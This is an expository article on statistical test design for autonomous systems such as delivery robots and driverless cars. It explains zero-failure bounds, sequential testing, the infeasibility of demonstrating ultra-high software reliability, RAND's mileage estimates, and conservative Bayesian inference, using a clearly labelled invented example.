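# Statistical Test Design for Autonomous Systems and the Limits of Sampling for Rare Failures

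## What a test campaign is asked to show

Statistical test design is the branch of applied statistics used to choose which trials to run, and how many, so that the results support a stated conclusion about a system. An autonomous system is a machine that carries out a delegated task without continuous human control, such as a driverless car or an undersea survey vehicle. Before such a machine enters service, its makers, buyers and regulators want evidence that it works and will seldom do harm. Much of that evidence comes from a test campaign, a planned series of trials on a track, on a street or in simulation. The trials are only a small sample of the situations the machine will meet, so testers need statistics to determine what they can conclude about its performance in service.

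"How much testing is enough?" a Pentagon test official asked the committee behind the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Department of the Air Force. He conceded that his office's proven test designs were not sufficient for systems with AI in them. The answer to his question depends on what the testing is for. A campaign may have to show how performance varies with conditions, which failure modes exist, or how often failures occur. A failure mode is a distinct way of failing, with its own cause and triggering conditions.

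Measuring how performance varies, finding failure modes and estimating how often failures occur require different trials, although all three involve operating the machine and recording what went wrong. To learn how performance varies, a tester sets the conditions deliberately and divides the trials evenly among them, with as many in rain as in dry weather even where rain is unusual. To find failure modes, the tester concentrates on conditions where trouble seems likely, and a hundred runs at dusk past reflective shop windows may be useful. To learn how often failures occur, the tester has to let conditions arise in the proportions of real use or correct the results for every departure from those proportions. Trials gathered for one purpose can be badly misleading when used for another. A deliberate search for failures produces far more of them per trial than ordinary service would, so its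 raw failure rate would be too high. A month of ordinary service may not include a single icy morning, so it may not show how the machine handles ice.

In *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Hong, Lian and colleagues (2021) reviewed the 126 cases then in the AI Incident Database, which draws on news reports. They judged that 72 concerned reliability, and 29 of those involved deaths or injuries. Typical causes were wrong predictions, poor data, biased models and deliberate attacks on the inputs. These cases are useful evidence about failure modes but provide almost no evidence about failure rates, because news reports do not count uneventful uses.

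### An invented delivery robot, and the vocabulary

An invented example, with invented numbers, makes the terms easier to learn. A delivery robot carries parcels through a town and crosses roads on its own. Its makers have the budget for 500 field crossings, which are crossings of real roads with staff watching. The town will license the robot only if it has no more than one collision per 10,000 crossings. The engineers suspect that five conditions matter and have picked two values of each to test.

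| Factor | One level | Other level |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Day | Night |
| Rain | Dry | Raining |
| Traffic speed | 30 km/h | 50 km/h |
| Road width | Two lanes | Four lanes |
| Pedestrians | None nearby | Several crossing at the same time |

A *factor* is a condition that the tester varies on purpose, and its *levels* are the values the tester sets it to. Some factors are hard to set. To test in rain, for example, the team must wait for it or use a sprinkler, and such practical limits shape many real campaigns. The *response* is what the team measures in each trial. It can be a yes or no, such as whether there was a collision, or a quantity, such as the miss distance, which is the smallest gap between the robot and a moving vehicle during the crossing. If the team records only whether there was a collision, engineers can't distinguish a crossing where a van missed the robot by ten centimetres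 from one on an empty road.

The *operational design domain*, a term from automated driving, is the set of conditions in which the makers intend the system to work, including places, weather, speeds and tasks. The robot's domain includes ordinary town streets by day and night, dry or wet, but excludes snow and motorways. The *operational profile* also specifies how often each condition occurs in real use. A rainy port and a dry inland town may fall within the same domain but have very different profiles.

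A *failure rate* is the probability of failure per trial, or the expected number of failures per mile or hour, under a stated operational profile. Engineers have long defined reliability similarly, as the probability that a system performs its intended functions under expected conditions. Hong and colleagues identify failure, time and environment as the elements of that definition, and each is open to argument. Time might be measured in miles for a car, but the number of calls to the algorithm makes more sense for an image classifier. Failure might mean a crash, but some studies of driverless cars count disengagements, when the automated driving stops and the human driver takes over, so the rates they report are not crash rates.

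A line of notation makes the link between conditions and rates exact. Let *x* stand for one combination of conditions in the operational design domain, π(*x*) for the share of real trials that take place under it, and *f*(*x*) for the probability that a trial under it ends in failure. The failure rate *r* is then the sum over all the combinations:

*r* = Σ π(*x*) *f*(*x*)

Studying how performance varies with conditions means studying *f*, while measuring how often failures occur means estimating *r*, a single number. Failure modes are the separate reasons why *f*(*x*) is above zero under certain conditions. The formula also shows that *r* can change without any change to the software, for example when the machine moves to a town with a different π.

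Knowing the failure rate *r* does not settle the other questions, because two machines with the same rate can fail under very different conditions. Suppose one machine fails once in 10,000 trials whatever the conditions, while another fails only under one combination of conditions, which occurs in one trial in 10,000 and always causes a failure. The second machine's makers could prevent every failure by keeping it out of that combination, but only if someone had identified it. A customer who meets that combination every day would see the machine fail every day.

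Two further terms describe the strength of a result. *Confidence* is a property of the method a tester uses to reach a statement. If a tester reports with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below some limit, then the method would give a true statement in at least 95% of campaigns if the campaign could be repeated many times. The limit reported for the failure rate is the *upper confidence bound*, the highest rate that the results do not rule out at that confidence. Confidence in this statistical sense is narrower than in everyday use, and narrower than the "justified confidence" of defence writing, which concerns whether users have good grounds for trusting a system.

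*Power* is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size when the difference exists. Suppose rain shortens the robot's miss distance by half a metre. A campaign with few wet crossings, or with a lot of scatter between crossings, could easily fail to detect the change. A finding of "no effect of rain" is worth little unless the tester can also say how large an effect the campaign would probably have detected.

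### Where the methods come from

Much of the design of experiments goes back to Ronald Fisher, a statistician who worked from 1919 at Rothamsted, an agricultural research station in England. Fisher wanted to compare fertilisers and crop varieties, but soil varies across a field and often affects yields more than the fertiliser does. He therefore assigned treatments to plots at random, compared neighbouring plots with similar soil, and repeated each treatment to measure the scatter in the results. Statisticians call these methods randomisation, blocking and replication, and *Applied Statistics in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Min, Song and colleagues, 2024) still lists them as the principles that matter when collecting data. Around 1950, industrial statisticians, including George Box at the chemical firm ICI, adapted the approach to factories. Chemical processes produce results in days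 rather than after a harvest, so experimenters could use the results of one small experiment to choose the next.

Reliability testing developed largely separately from this, for electronic parts and other hardware that engineers could run in quantity until the units broke. Min and colleagues describe a modern case, the graphics processors in the Titan supercomputer, which stood in 200 cabinets. Two kinds of error could lead to a processor being replaced: a memory error and a lost connection to the host computer. A statistical model of the failure times showed that a processor's life depended on its cabinet and its position inside the cabinet, and that the failure times for the two kinds of error were highly correlated. One set of records was enough to separate two failure modes, compare locations and describe how long the units lasted, because thousands of near-identical units ran side by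 side and many of them failed. The team with the delivery robot does not have these conditions.

### Why autonomous systems strain the methods

The older methods depend on three conditions: nearby settings tend to give similar results, the thing under test stays the same during the test, and everyone can tell when it has failed. Hong and colleagues consider the methods for hardware mature and software typically harder to test. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) says that comprehensive testing of the traditional kind is no longer feasible for many AI components. The reasons it gives reflect one underlying difficulty, which is that testers can no longer safely generalise from the tests they ran.

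That guidebook attributes the problem to machine learning, in which a model learns its procedure from examples instead of getting it from a programmer, and treats older rule-based AI as ordinary software. This distinction seems a little too neat. Its companion volume, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), warns that large software can be nearly impossible to analyse comprehensively even without machine learning. It also attributes much of the difficulty to the absence of a human operator. Testers could rely on an operator to notice glare or a wandering dog and adjust. Without an operator, the machine has to handle these inputs and the test campaign has to cover them.

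These inputs include temperature, precipitation, illumination, wind, sun angle and other weather conditions, as well as terrain, the clutter of vehicles, pedestrians and wildlife, and the different numbers, distances and timings in which all of these can appear. The Department of Defense thinks the possible combinations could easily run to billions or trillions. According to the National Academies, the Air Force's 412th Test Wing, at Edwards Air Force Base in California, flies more than 1,900 test missions a year. At that pace, flying one mission for each of a billion combinations would take about half a million years. No sensible tester wants to try every combination, since most of them surely differ in ways that don't matter, but it is hard to know which differences do.

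For many older machines, engineers can use physics to predict behaviour between tested conditions. An engineer who has tested a brake at 40 and 60 km/h can say a good deal about 50. A learned component may have no physical model that predicts its output, and its behaviour can change abruptly between inputs that look alike to a person. The autonomy guidebook gives the example of a vision system that is supposed to recognise stop signs but responds to a certain shade of red, whatever the shape. Such a system could pass every test with real stop signs and then halt for a red awning. Some computer-vision models have hundreds of millions of parameters, most with no plain meaning, so inspecting the model seldom reveals the flaw in advance.

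The written operational design domain does not protect against this, because a learned component is also limited by the range of its training data, which nobody wrote down. Hong and colleagues count that range as part of the system's environment. A person on a mobility scooter under a plastic rain cover is within the robot's official domain of town streets in the rain, but may look quite unlike anything in its software's training images. The National Academies committee calls it certain that deployed models will meet conditions absent from their training data and behave in unanticipated ways.

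The robot's actions also affect what it senses next. When it edges off the kerb, a driver may brake and a waiting pedestrian may step into the gap, so the robot's sensors register a scene that its own movement helped to create. Testing an image classifier involves no such feedback, because its answer to one picture has no influence on the next. Defence testers describe the cycle as observe, orient, decide, act. According to the Department of Defense, delay, noise or poor calibration in any part of the cycle can cause larger problems in the rest, and a system can fail as a whole even though every component passed its own tests. The natural unit of testing is therefore the entire crossing, which costs far more to test than a picture. Replaying recorded sensor data through a new version of the software costs less, but the drivers and pedestrians in the recording cannot react to what the new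 version does.

Feedback also adds to the variation between runs. The team can set all five factors to the same levels twice and get two different crossings, because a car arrives half a second later or a raindrop lands on the lens. One run without a failure is therefore weak evidence about those conditions. Repeating the run provides more evidence, but it uses up trials that could have gone to untested conditions, and the Department of Defense says plainly that running the same conditions over and over does not characterise a system. The robot's team faces this trade-off in deciding how to use its 500 crossings.

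Meanwhile, updates to an autonomous system's software may arrive weekly or even daily, and each leaves the tester with results for a version no longer in use. A programmer who corrects one rule can often say what else the correction affects, but retraining a neural network may shift parameters throughout it, which makes it much harder to argue that results from last month's night crossings still apply. The National Academies committee wants every substantive update to a safety-critical or mission-critical military system to pass an operational test before fielding. It expects most later rounds to be shorter, with their extent depending on how much has changed.

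Finally, the team has to define success, which can be hard for autonomous behaviour. The Department of Defense describes engineers trying to write a requirement that a robot arm avoid objects while it picks up a tool. "The arm shall not contact objects" contradicts the instruction to grasp the tool. A list of forbidden objects omits any that nobody anticipated, and a requirement for sensible avoidance gives a tester nothing definite to measure. Scoring the parts doesn't solve the problem, since technical measures of a module or a system may not track how well it does its job in the field, as the think tank CNAS (2025) points out. For the delivery robot, a collision is easy to define. But a robot that never leaves the kerb has no collisions either, and one that forces cars to brake hard at every crossing might stay within the town's limit for months. The team has to decide before the first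 crossing whether to record waiting times and hard braking as well as collisions, because it can't recover that data afterwards.

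## How many failure-free tests a failure rate requires

Suppose the delivery robot completes all 500 of its field crossings without a collision. The makers cannot use this record as proof that the robot meets the town's limit of one collision per 10,000 crossings, because a robot that collided once in every 1,000 crossings, ten times too often, would also complete 500 without a collision about 61% of the time. The town needs enough collision-free crossings that an unsafe robot would be unlikely to complete them all, and a short calculation gives the number.

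### The zero-failure bound

Let *p* be the probability of a collision in one crossing, and assume that crossings are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not change the probability of a collision in the next. The robot completes one crossing safely with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* crossings in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* = 0.001 and *n* = 500, this is the 61% above.

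To claim with confidence *C* that the failure rate is no higher than *p*, a tester needs enough crossings that a robot with a rate of *p* would have only a 1 − *C* chance of a perfect record:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 1 − *C*

Taking logarithms of both sides gives the number of trials:

*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*)

In a *zero-failure test*, a system passes only if it completes a fixed number of trials without a failure. For the town's limit (*p* = 0.0001) and 95% confidence, the formula requires 29,956 crossings without a collision, about sixty times the team's budget.

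When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*, and ln(0.05) is very nearly −3, so *n* is about 3/*p*. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. Equivalently, after *n* trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. The robot's 500 crossings therefore rule out only failure rates above about 0.6% (one collision in 167 crossings), which is sixty times the limit.

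Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% replaces the 3 with 4.6, so it requires only about 50% more trials. Showing a failure rate ten times lower requires ten times as many trials at any given confidence level.

A tester can also design a test that allows one or two failures. The probability of at most one collision in *n* crossings is (1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹, which equals 5% when *n* is about 4.74/*p*. If the test allows two collisions, *n* is about 6.30/*p*. For the robot, these are roughly 47,400 and 63,000 crossings.

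Before the test starts, the team has to choose how many collisions it will allow. Suppose it plans a zero-failure test, has a collision at crossing 20,000, and then extends the test to 47,400 crossings because a test of that length allows one collision. The team has then given itself two chances to pass, so a robot exactly at the town's limit would pass about 7.6% of the time, instead of the 5% that the team reports.

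### The cost to good systems

A zero-failure test protects the town better than it protects the makers. A robot twice as safe as the limit would still have about 1.5 collisions on average in 29,956 crossings, so it would pass only 22% of the time. To have a 95% chance of passing, a robot would need to be nearly sixty times as safe as the town requires. Allowing some collisions helps good robots, at the price of a longer test:

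| Collisions allowed | Crossings needed | Chance of passing if twice as safe as the limit | Chance of passing if ten times as safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,956 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | about 47,400 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | about 63,000 | 39% | 97% |

In all three tests, a robot exactly at the limit passes 5% of the time.

The statistician Abraham Wald found a way to shorten such tests during the Second World War, when the American military wanted to inspect supplies with fewer trials. In his *sequential test*, the tester checks the evidence after every trial and stops once it is strong enough either way. The tester first chooses a clearly good failure rate and an unacceptable one, such as one collision per 100,000 crossings and one per 10,000 for the robot. After each crossing, the tester divides the probability of the results so far at the good rate by their probability at the bad rate. A crossing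 without a collision multiplies this ratio by about 1.00009, and a collision divides it by ten. If the tester accepts a 5% risk of failing a good robot and a 5% risk of passing a bad one, the robot passes when the ratio reaches 19 and fails when it falls to 1/19.

With no collisions, the ratio reaches 19 after about 32,700 crossings, and each collision adds roughly 25,600 to the number needed. Two collisions within about the first 18,500 crossings end the test in failure. A robot at the good rate would need about 42,000 crossings on average. The fixed test in the last row of the table, which gives the town and the makers nearly the same protection, needs 63,000. A robot at the bad rate would fail after about 25,000 crossings on average, only about 4,000 sooner than in the fixed test if the team stopped that test at the third collision.

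Wald's method saves about a third of the testing on average when the robot is good, but an unlucky run can last longer than the fixed-length test, especially if the true failure rate lies between the two rates the tester named. The method also doesn't help a team with 500 crossings, since a robot needs at least 32,700 crossings to pass.

### Software that must almost never fail

Thirty thousand crossings would be expensive, but a larger company could probably manage them. Some requirements are far stricter. Civil aviation regulators wanted critical equipment to fail catastrophically less than once in a billion flight hours. As airliners came to depend on software, researchers asked whether any test could show that a program was this reliable.

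Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, argued that none could. The two NASA engineers considered a system with a permitted failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in a 10-hour mission. Such a system would run for about 10¹⁰ hours on average before failing. They calculated how long a tester would expect to wait for a single failure while running several copies side by side:

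| Copies on test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

They consider these systems so costly that testers could rarely afford more than ten copies. Even these test times are too short for a sound conclusion. A zero-failure test at 95% confidence would take three times as long. If testers instead stop at the first failure and accept a 5% risk of rejecting a system that meets the requirement, a system ten times worse than required would pass more than half the time. Waiting for three failures cuts the chance of passing such a system to about 1%, but the test then lasts 342 years with 10,000 copies.

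Engineers usually fix bugs as they find them during testing, but projecting the resulting improvement can still require impractically long tests. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment by Nagel and Skrivan. One program failed on 98% of its inputs after the first bug was removed and on 0.08% after the sixth. They fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the failure rates and extended it. A system that handles ten inputs a second would need a failure rate of about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input, and the line drops below that level after 23 bugs have been removed. Each bug is harder to find than the last, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs in the experiment, the equivalent times ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These estimates also assume that the line stays straight for more than eleven orders of magnitude beyond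 the data, which nobody could check.

Running tests faster than real time helps in special cases. If a system receives one input a month and a tester can try one every tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 16 days. But a digital flight control system processes ten or more inputs a second in ordinary use, so faster testing would save little time.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reported similar diminishing returns in a military-style command and control system. Its average time to failure rose less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054 units of running time, while the total time on test rose nearly twelvefold. They explain that engineers find and remove the bugs that cause frequent failures early. The remaining bugs are rare, so they take a long time to find, and fixing them improves reliability only slightly.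 In some large systems, about a third of the bugs caused errors only about once in every 5,000 years of execution.

### Why separately written versions do not help

Engineers build reliable hardware from less reliable parts by using several copies and taking a majority vote. The same approach seems promising for software. Three teams write the program separately and the system follows the majority, so it fails only when at least two versions fail on the same input. If each version fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, at least two will fail together on about three inputs in 10¹². Testers can check each version's rate of one in a million far more easily than they can check the system's rate directly.

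The weak point is the assumption that the versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli calculated the failure probability of a system that runs once a second for an hour. It is about 10⁻⁸ if the versions are independent, but without that assumption it could be anywhere from zero to about 10⁻², even with each version just as reliable. To narrow the range, testers would have to measure how often versions fail together. Such joint failures must be extremely rare, so measuring them would require the same impossible test.

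Knight and Leveson found direct evidence against independence, at least for less reliable programs. They ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs each, and the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini point out that this can happen even when the teams writing the programs share no ideas or mistakes, because some inputs are harder than others. For example, two separately written vision programs might both have trouble detecting a pedestrian in front of a low sun.

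Butler and Finelli give a good reason to doubt that a better experiment could show that versions of very reliable software fail independently. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in ten million hours, a thousand times more often than independence implies. A century of testing would most likely include no joint failure, and the researchers would wrongly conclude that the versions were independent. So although experiments can refute independence when failures are common, they cannot confirm it when failures are very rare.

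### The limits of a perfect record

Littlewood and Strigini also calculated what a tester can conclude from a program that has never failed. They used a Bayesian calculation, which starts from the tester's beliefs before the test, and assumed the tester had no prior opinion about the failure rate. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, the probability that the program will run for at least another *t* hours without failing is *t*₀/(*t* + *t*₀). A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of surviving another 1,000, and it would need a billion failure-free hours to have an even chance of surviving another billion.

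They argued that a requirement can be meaningful even if nobody can test it, and their reasoning is persuasive. At 10⁻⁹ failures an hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems, so the requirement is sensible. They considered whether formal proofs, good engineering practice and experience with earlier products could supply the missing evidence, and expected the combination to support only slightly stronger claims.

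*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) kept the main conclusion of the same two authors' earlier work but corrected a common misreading of it. Other writers had credited them with a fixed limit, often a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵, below which no claim about software could be credible. They had never proposed one. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing someone will pay for, and cheap computing had moved it by making very long simulated tests possible. The doubt is then about the simulation and the *oracle*, the procedure that decides whether each output was correct. Requirements had also become stricter. Britain's Sizewell B nuclear plant needed a protection system that would fail on no more than one demand in 10⁷, while the requirement for a proposed newer reactor was one in 10⁹.

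### How many miles a driverless car would need

Road deaths are rare per mile, so driverless cars raise the same problem. In the United States in 2013, people died in road crashes at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they did as well or better. Their results for deaths, injuries and crashes were:

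| What the test has to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, if no failures occur (95% confidence) | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% (95% confidence) | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% below the human one (95% confidence, 80% power) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

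The 275 million miles in the first row come from the zero-failure bound, counting each mile as one trial. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover them. Driverless fleets have since grown well beyond 100 cars, so the same mileage would take less time.

The figure in the second row is much larger because it is for estimating the rate instead of setting an upper limit on it. The uncertainty in a count of *x* failures is roughly √*x*, so the relative uncertainty is 1/√*x*. To estimate the rate to within 20% at 95% confidence, the tester needs (1.96/0.2)² failures, or about 96. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, 96 deaths take 8.8 billion miles.

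For the third row, the cars have to be better than human drivers, and the test has to be able to detect it. Let *H* be the human rate and λ the rate of the driverless cars. The required mileage is

*n* = λ × ((1.645 + *z*) / (*H* − λ))²

where 1.645 corresponds to 95% confidence and *z* depends on the power. If the cars are 20% safer and the tester accepts 50% power, *z* is zero and *n* is about 5 billion miles. At 80% power, *z* is 0.842 and *n* rises to 11 billion. The difference *H* − λ is squared in the denominator, so small improvements are very hard to detect. An improvement of 5% would take 215 billion miles, a figure that Kalra and Paddock call "almost ludicrous".

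People cite both 5 billion and 11 billion miles as RAND's answer. The report and the journal version, *Driving to safety* (2016), both contain the two figures, and their mileages match throughout. The two figures differ only in statistical power. A company that drove 5 billion miles would have an even chance of failing to show a real improvement.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), which quotes the 5 billion miles, objects that such calculations rely on the normal distribution (the bell curve), which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection is fair for short records but matters less here, because RAND's cars would have about 43 deaths in 5 billion miles and 99 in 11 billion. Using the exact distribution for counts instead raises the 11 billion to between 13 and 14 billion. The 275 million miles do not depend on the normal distribution.

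The human benchmark is uncertain too. Deaths fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so a benchmark set at the start of a twenty-year test could be outdated by the end. Drivers also fail to report many crashes and injuries. Kalra and Paddock assumed a fixed, known benchmark to keep the required mileage as low as possible. They noted that testing could require less driving if society accepted cars that might be slightly worse than human drivers and the cars were in fact better, because the test would only have to rule out a rate well above the human one.

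### What the bounds assume

These calculations all assume that the trials are independent, that they represent real use, that the system stays the same, and that somebody notices every failure. Each assumption can be false in an ordinary test campaign, and most such errors make the system look safer than it is.

Independence is probably the easiest assumption to violate. Suppose the team makes the full 29,956 crossings in 150 sessions of about 200, each at one place on one day. The robot has a fault that appears in one session in 200, perhaps when a sensor warms up in a certain way, and during such a session it collides on every fifth crossing. Its overall rate is one collision per 1,000 crossings, ten times the limit. If the crossings were independent, the team would see about 30 collisions, and the robot would have practically no chance of passing. But because the fault affects whole sessions,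 the team has only 150 trials of it, and there is a 47% chance that the fault never appears and the robot records no collisions.

Milder clustering has a milder effect, which survey statisticians estimate with a standard formula. If each session has *m* crossings and the correlation between outcomes in the same session is ρ, then *n* crossings are worth about

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Take the team's real budget of 500 crossings, made in 25 sessions of 20. With a correlation of only 0.1, they are worth about 172, and the upper confidence bound rises from 0.6% to 1.7%. With a correlation of 1, they are worth 25, and the bound is 11%. A campaign without failures gives the team no way to estimate ρ for collisions, so it has to judge from other measurements, such as how much miss distances vary between sessions.

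A representative profile matters because the bound applies only to the mix of conditions in the test. For example, a robot might never collide by day but average two collisions per 10,000 crossings at night. If only 10% of the test crossings are at night, the robot has a 55% chance of passing the zero-failure test. If 60% of its crossings in service are at night, it will average 1.2 collisions per 10,000 crossings, which is over the limit.

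The third assumption conflicts with the way companies develop software. If the team can make 500 crossings a week and releases an update every week, no version is tested on more than 500 crossings. As Littlewood and Strigini observe, a repair can introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse that fault could be, even if the team believes the update is an improvement. In the journal version of their paper, Kalra and Paddock add that developers will surely improve a car during a test that lasts years, so they may need still more miles to show that the final car is safe.

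Finally, the upper bound assumes that observers record every failure. If they record only half, the true bound is twice the reported one, so 500 apparently clean crossings rule out only rates above 1.2%. Observers are unlikely to miss a collision with a van, but they might not see the robot brush a parked bicycle. The staff who watch the crossings can also prevent failures that would otherwise count. When one of them stops the robot in front of a car, no collision is recorded, although one might have happened in service. Companies that test cars with safety drivers have to reconstruct what would have happened without the driver's intervention, so their failure counts depend partly on that reconstruction.

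### A separate bound for each condition

Even if all four assumptions hold, the bound describes an average over conditions. Suppose one crossing in ten is in the rain. A campaign of 30,000 clean crossings then includes about 3,000 wet ones, which by the rule of three rule out only collision rates above 0.1% in the rain, ten times the town's limit. To show that the robot meets the limit in rain, the team needs 29,956 clean wet crossings. To show this for each of the 32 combinations of the robot's five factors, it needs nearly a million crossings. If the team also wants 95% confidence that all 32 combinations meet the limit, it can divide the 5% risk of error among them, which raises the total to about two million.

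Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, applied the bound in this way to real driving data. They studied software that finds cars in the output of lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. The software discards any detection whose uncertainty is above a threshold. The goal was that, on average, only a small share of the detections accepted in each frame (one snapshot from the sensor) would be wrong, such as a car that is not there. Engineers can choose a threshold that achieves this in clear weather, but the guarantee covers only data like those they used to choose it. Patel and Jung therefore tested the threshold separately in rain and at long distance. These are potential *triggering conditions*, the term in road-vehicle safety standards for circumstances that can set off hazardous behaviour.

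For a limit of 1%, the zero-failure bound requires at least 299 independent units of data to choose a threshold in a condition and 368 to test it there. Testing requires more units because the researchers split the 5% risk of error between wrongly passing and wrongly failing the threshold. For a limit of 0.1%, choosing a threshold requires at least 2,995 units. These minimums apply only if no unit contains a wrong detection that the software accepted.

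One of the two datasets, nuScenes, seems to have enough frames for the 1% limit but has too few scenes. Its 6,019 evaluation frames come from only 150 scenes of about 20 seconds each. Consecutive frames are half a second apart and show mostly the same cars from nearly the same position, so they are far from independent. The 150 scenes are fewer than the 299 units needed just to choose a threshold, and only 24 of them were in daylight rain.

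The choice of unit greatly changed the results. When Patel and Jung treated frames as independent, 168 of their 240 tests gave a definite answer about whether a threshold still met its limit in the new condition. When they treated scenes and other continuous recordings as the units, only 5 did, all at a much looser limit of 10%. Even 5 may be too many, since several nuScenes scenes can come from the same drive on the same day.

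At the 1% limit, thresholds that passed in a new condition kept at most 29% of the correct detections. The software reported few false cars partly because it also discarded most of the real ones, so the researchers recommend a second target for missed objects.

Testers can remedy the shortage of rain data by making rain a larger share of the recordings than it is of ordinary driving. The overall average then no longer reflects ordinary driving, but the extra recordings provide the independent units needed for a test in rain.

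## Adding evidence from outside the tests: priors, proofs and earlier versions

The zero-failure bound uses only the results of the trials. The robot's makers also know, for example, how they designed the brakes, what happened in simulation and how last year's model behaved in another town. *Bayesian inference* is the standard way to combine such knowledge with test results. Before the test, the tester assigns a probability to each possible failure rate. These probabilities form the *prior*. After the test, the tester multiplies each one by the chance that a robot with that failure rate would produce the observed results, then rescales the products so that they add up to one. This gives the *posterior*. If 95% of the posterior lies at or below one collision in 10,000 crossings, a Bayesian has 95% confidence that the robot meets the town's limit. Confidence here means a degree of belief about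 this one robot rather than a property of the test method.

A tester with no outside knowledge might choose a *uniform* prior, which gives every failure rate from 0 to 1 the same weight. After *n* trials without a failure, the chance that the next *n* are also free of failures is then

(*n* + 1) / (2*n* + 1)

or about one half, which matches Littlewood and Strigini's result for hours of running. Strigini (2021) concludes that assessors have to count what they knew before the test.

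### Why the choice of prior is risky

The uniform prior is less neutral than it looks. It implies a 50% chance that the robot collides in more than half of its crossings, and only a one in 10,000 chance that it meets the town's limit. Nobody who believed that would let the robot cross a road. With this prior, the team needs 29,955 clean crossings to be 95% confident that the robot meets the limit, only one fewer than with the zero-failure test.

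A better-informed prior can err in the opposite direction. Suppose the makers are 90% confident that the collision rate is no higher than one in 100,000. A textbook calculation needs a complete probability distribution, and testers often pick a beta distribution because it keeps the algebra simple. One beta distribution that fits the makers' statement (with parameters 1 and about 230,000) places almost all of their remaining 10% doubt below the town's limit. It leaves a chance of only one in ten billion that the rate is above the limit, so the robot would pass without making a single crossing.

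### Conservative Bayesian inference

*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) began a line of work, called *conservative Bayesian inference*, that avoids this problem. Assessors state only the part of their prior belief that they can defend. Many priors are consistent with that partial statement, and the assessors use the one that leads to the most pessimistic conclusion.

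Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, worked out the worst prior for a claim about an upper limit. Let θ be the prior confidence that the failure rate is no higher than some goal ε, and let *p* be the limit to be shown. For a test without failures, the worst prior has just two points. It puts all of θ at ε, the highest rate that the belief allows. It puts the remaining 1 − θ just above *p*, since a robot there breaks the limit but is as hard as possible to expose by testing. The confidence after *n* clean trials is at least

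θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

For the robot, θ is 0.9, ε is 0.00001 and *p* is 0.0001. The odds that the robot meets the limit start at 9 to 1 and have to reach 19 to 1, a probability of 95%. Each clean crossing multiplies the odds by about 1.00009, so the team needs about 8,300 crossings instead of 29,956. Wald's sequential test with these two rates has the same multiplier, and it needs the same 32,700 crossings as a team that starts from even odds.

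| Prior confidence that the rate is at most one in 100,000 | Clean crossings needed for 95% confidence in the town's limit |
|---|---|
| 10% | about 57,100 |
| 50% | about 32,700 |
| 80% | about 17,300 |
| 90% | about 8,300 |
| 95% | none |

A team whose prior confidence is below about 56% would need more crossings than the zero-failure test requires. No number of failure-free crossings supports a limit stricter than one in 100,000, because the makers claimed nothing about lower rates.

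A single collision greatly increases the number of crossings needed under this method. The makers' belief covers every rate up to one in 100,000, including rates so low that a collision would be extremely unlikely. After a collision, the worst prior therefore puts the 90% at the lowest rate the makers consider possible, so the collision counts as evidence for the bad 10%. If that lowest rate is one in ten million, a team with one collision needs about 77,000 crossings, compared with 47,400 for an ordinary test that allows one collision.

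The worst prior also depends on the question. Zhao and colleagues show that the worst prior for the *average* failure rate gives too optimistic an answer when used to claim an upper limit. Their results assume independent trials, but *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) argues that Bayesian assessors can do without that assumption.

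### Where a 90% belief could come from, and what happens if it is wrong

Zhao and colleagues suggest starting with how many of the systems that passed the same verification proved free of dangerous faults after long service. Clean runs in simulation could add to this evidence. They put most hope in a simple safety subsystem that uses no machine learning, such as a watchdog that stops the robot whenever something comes too close. Engineers can verify such a program by conventional methods.

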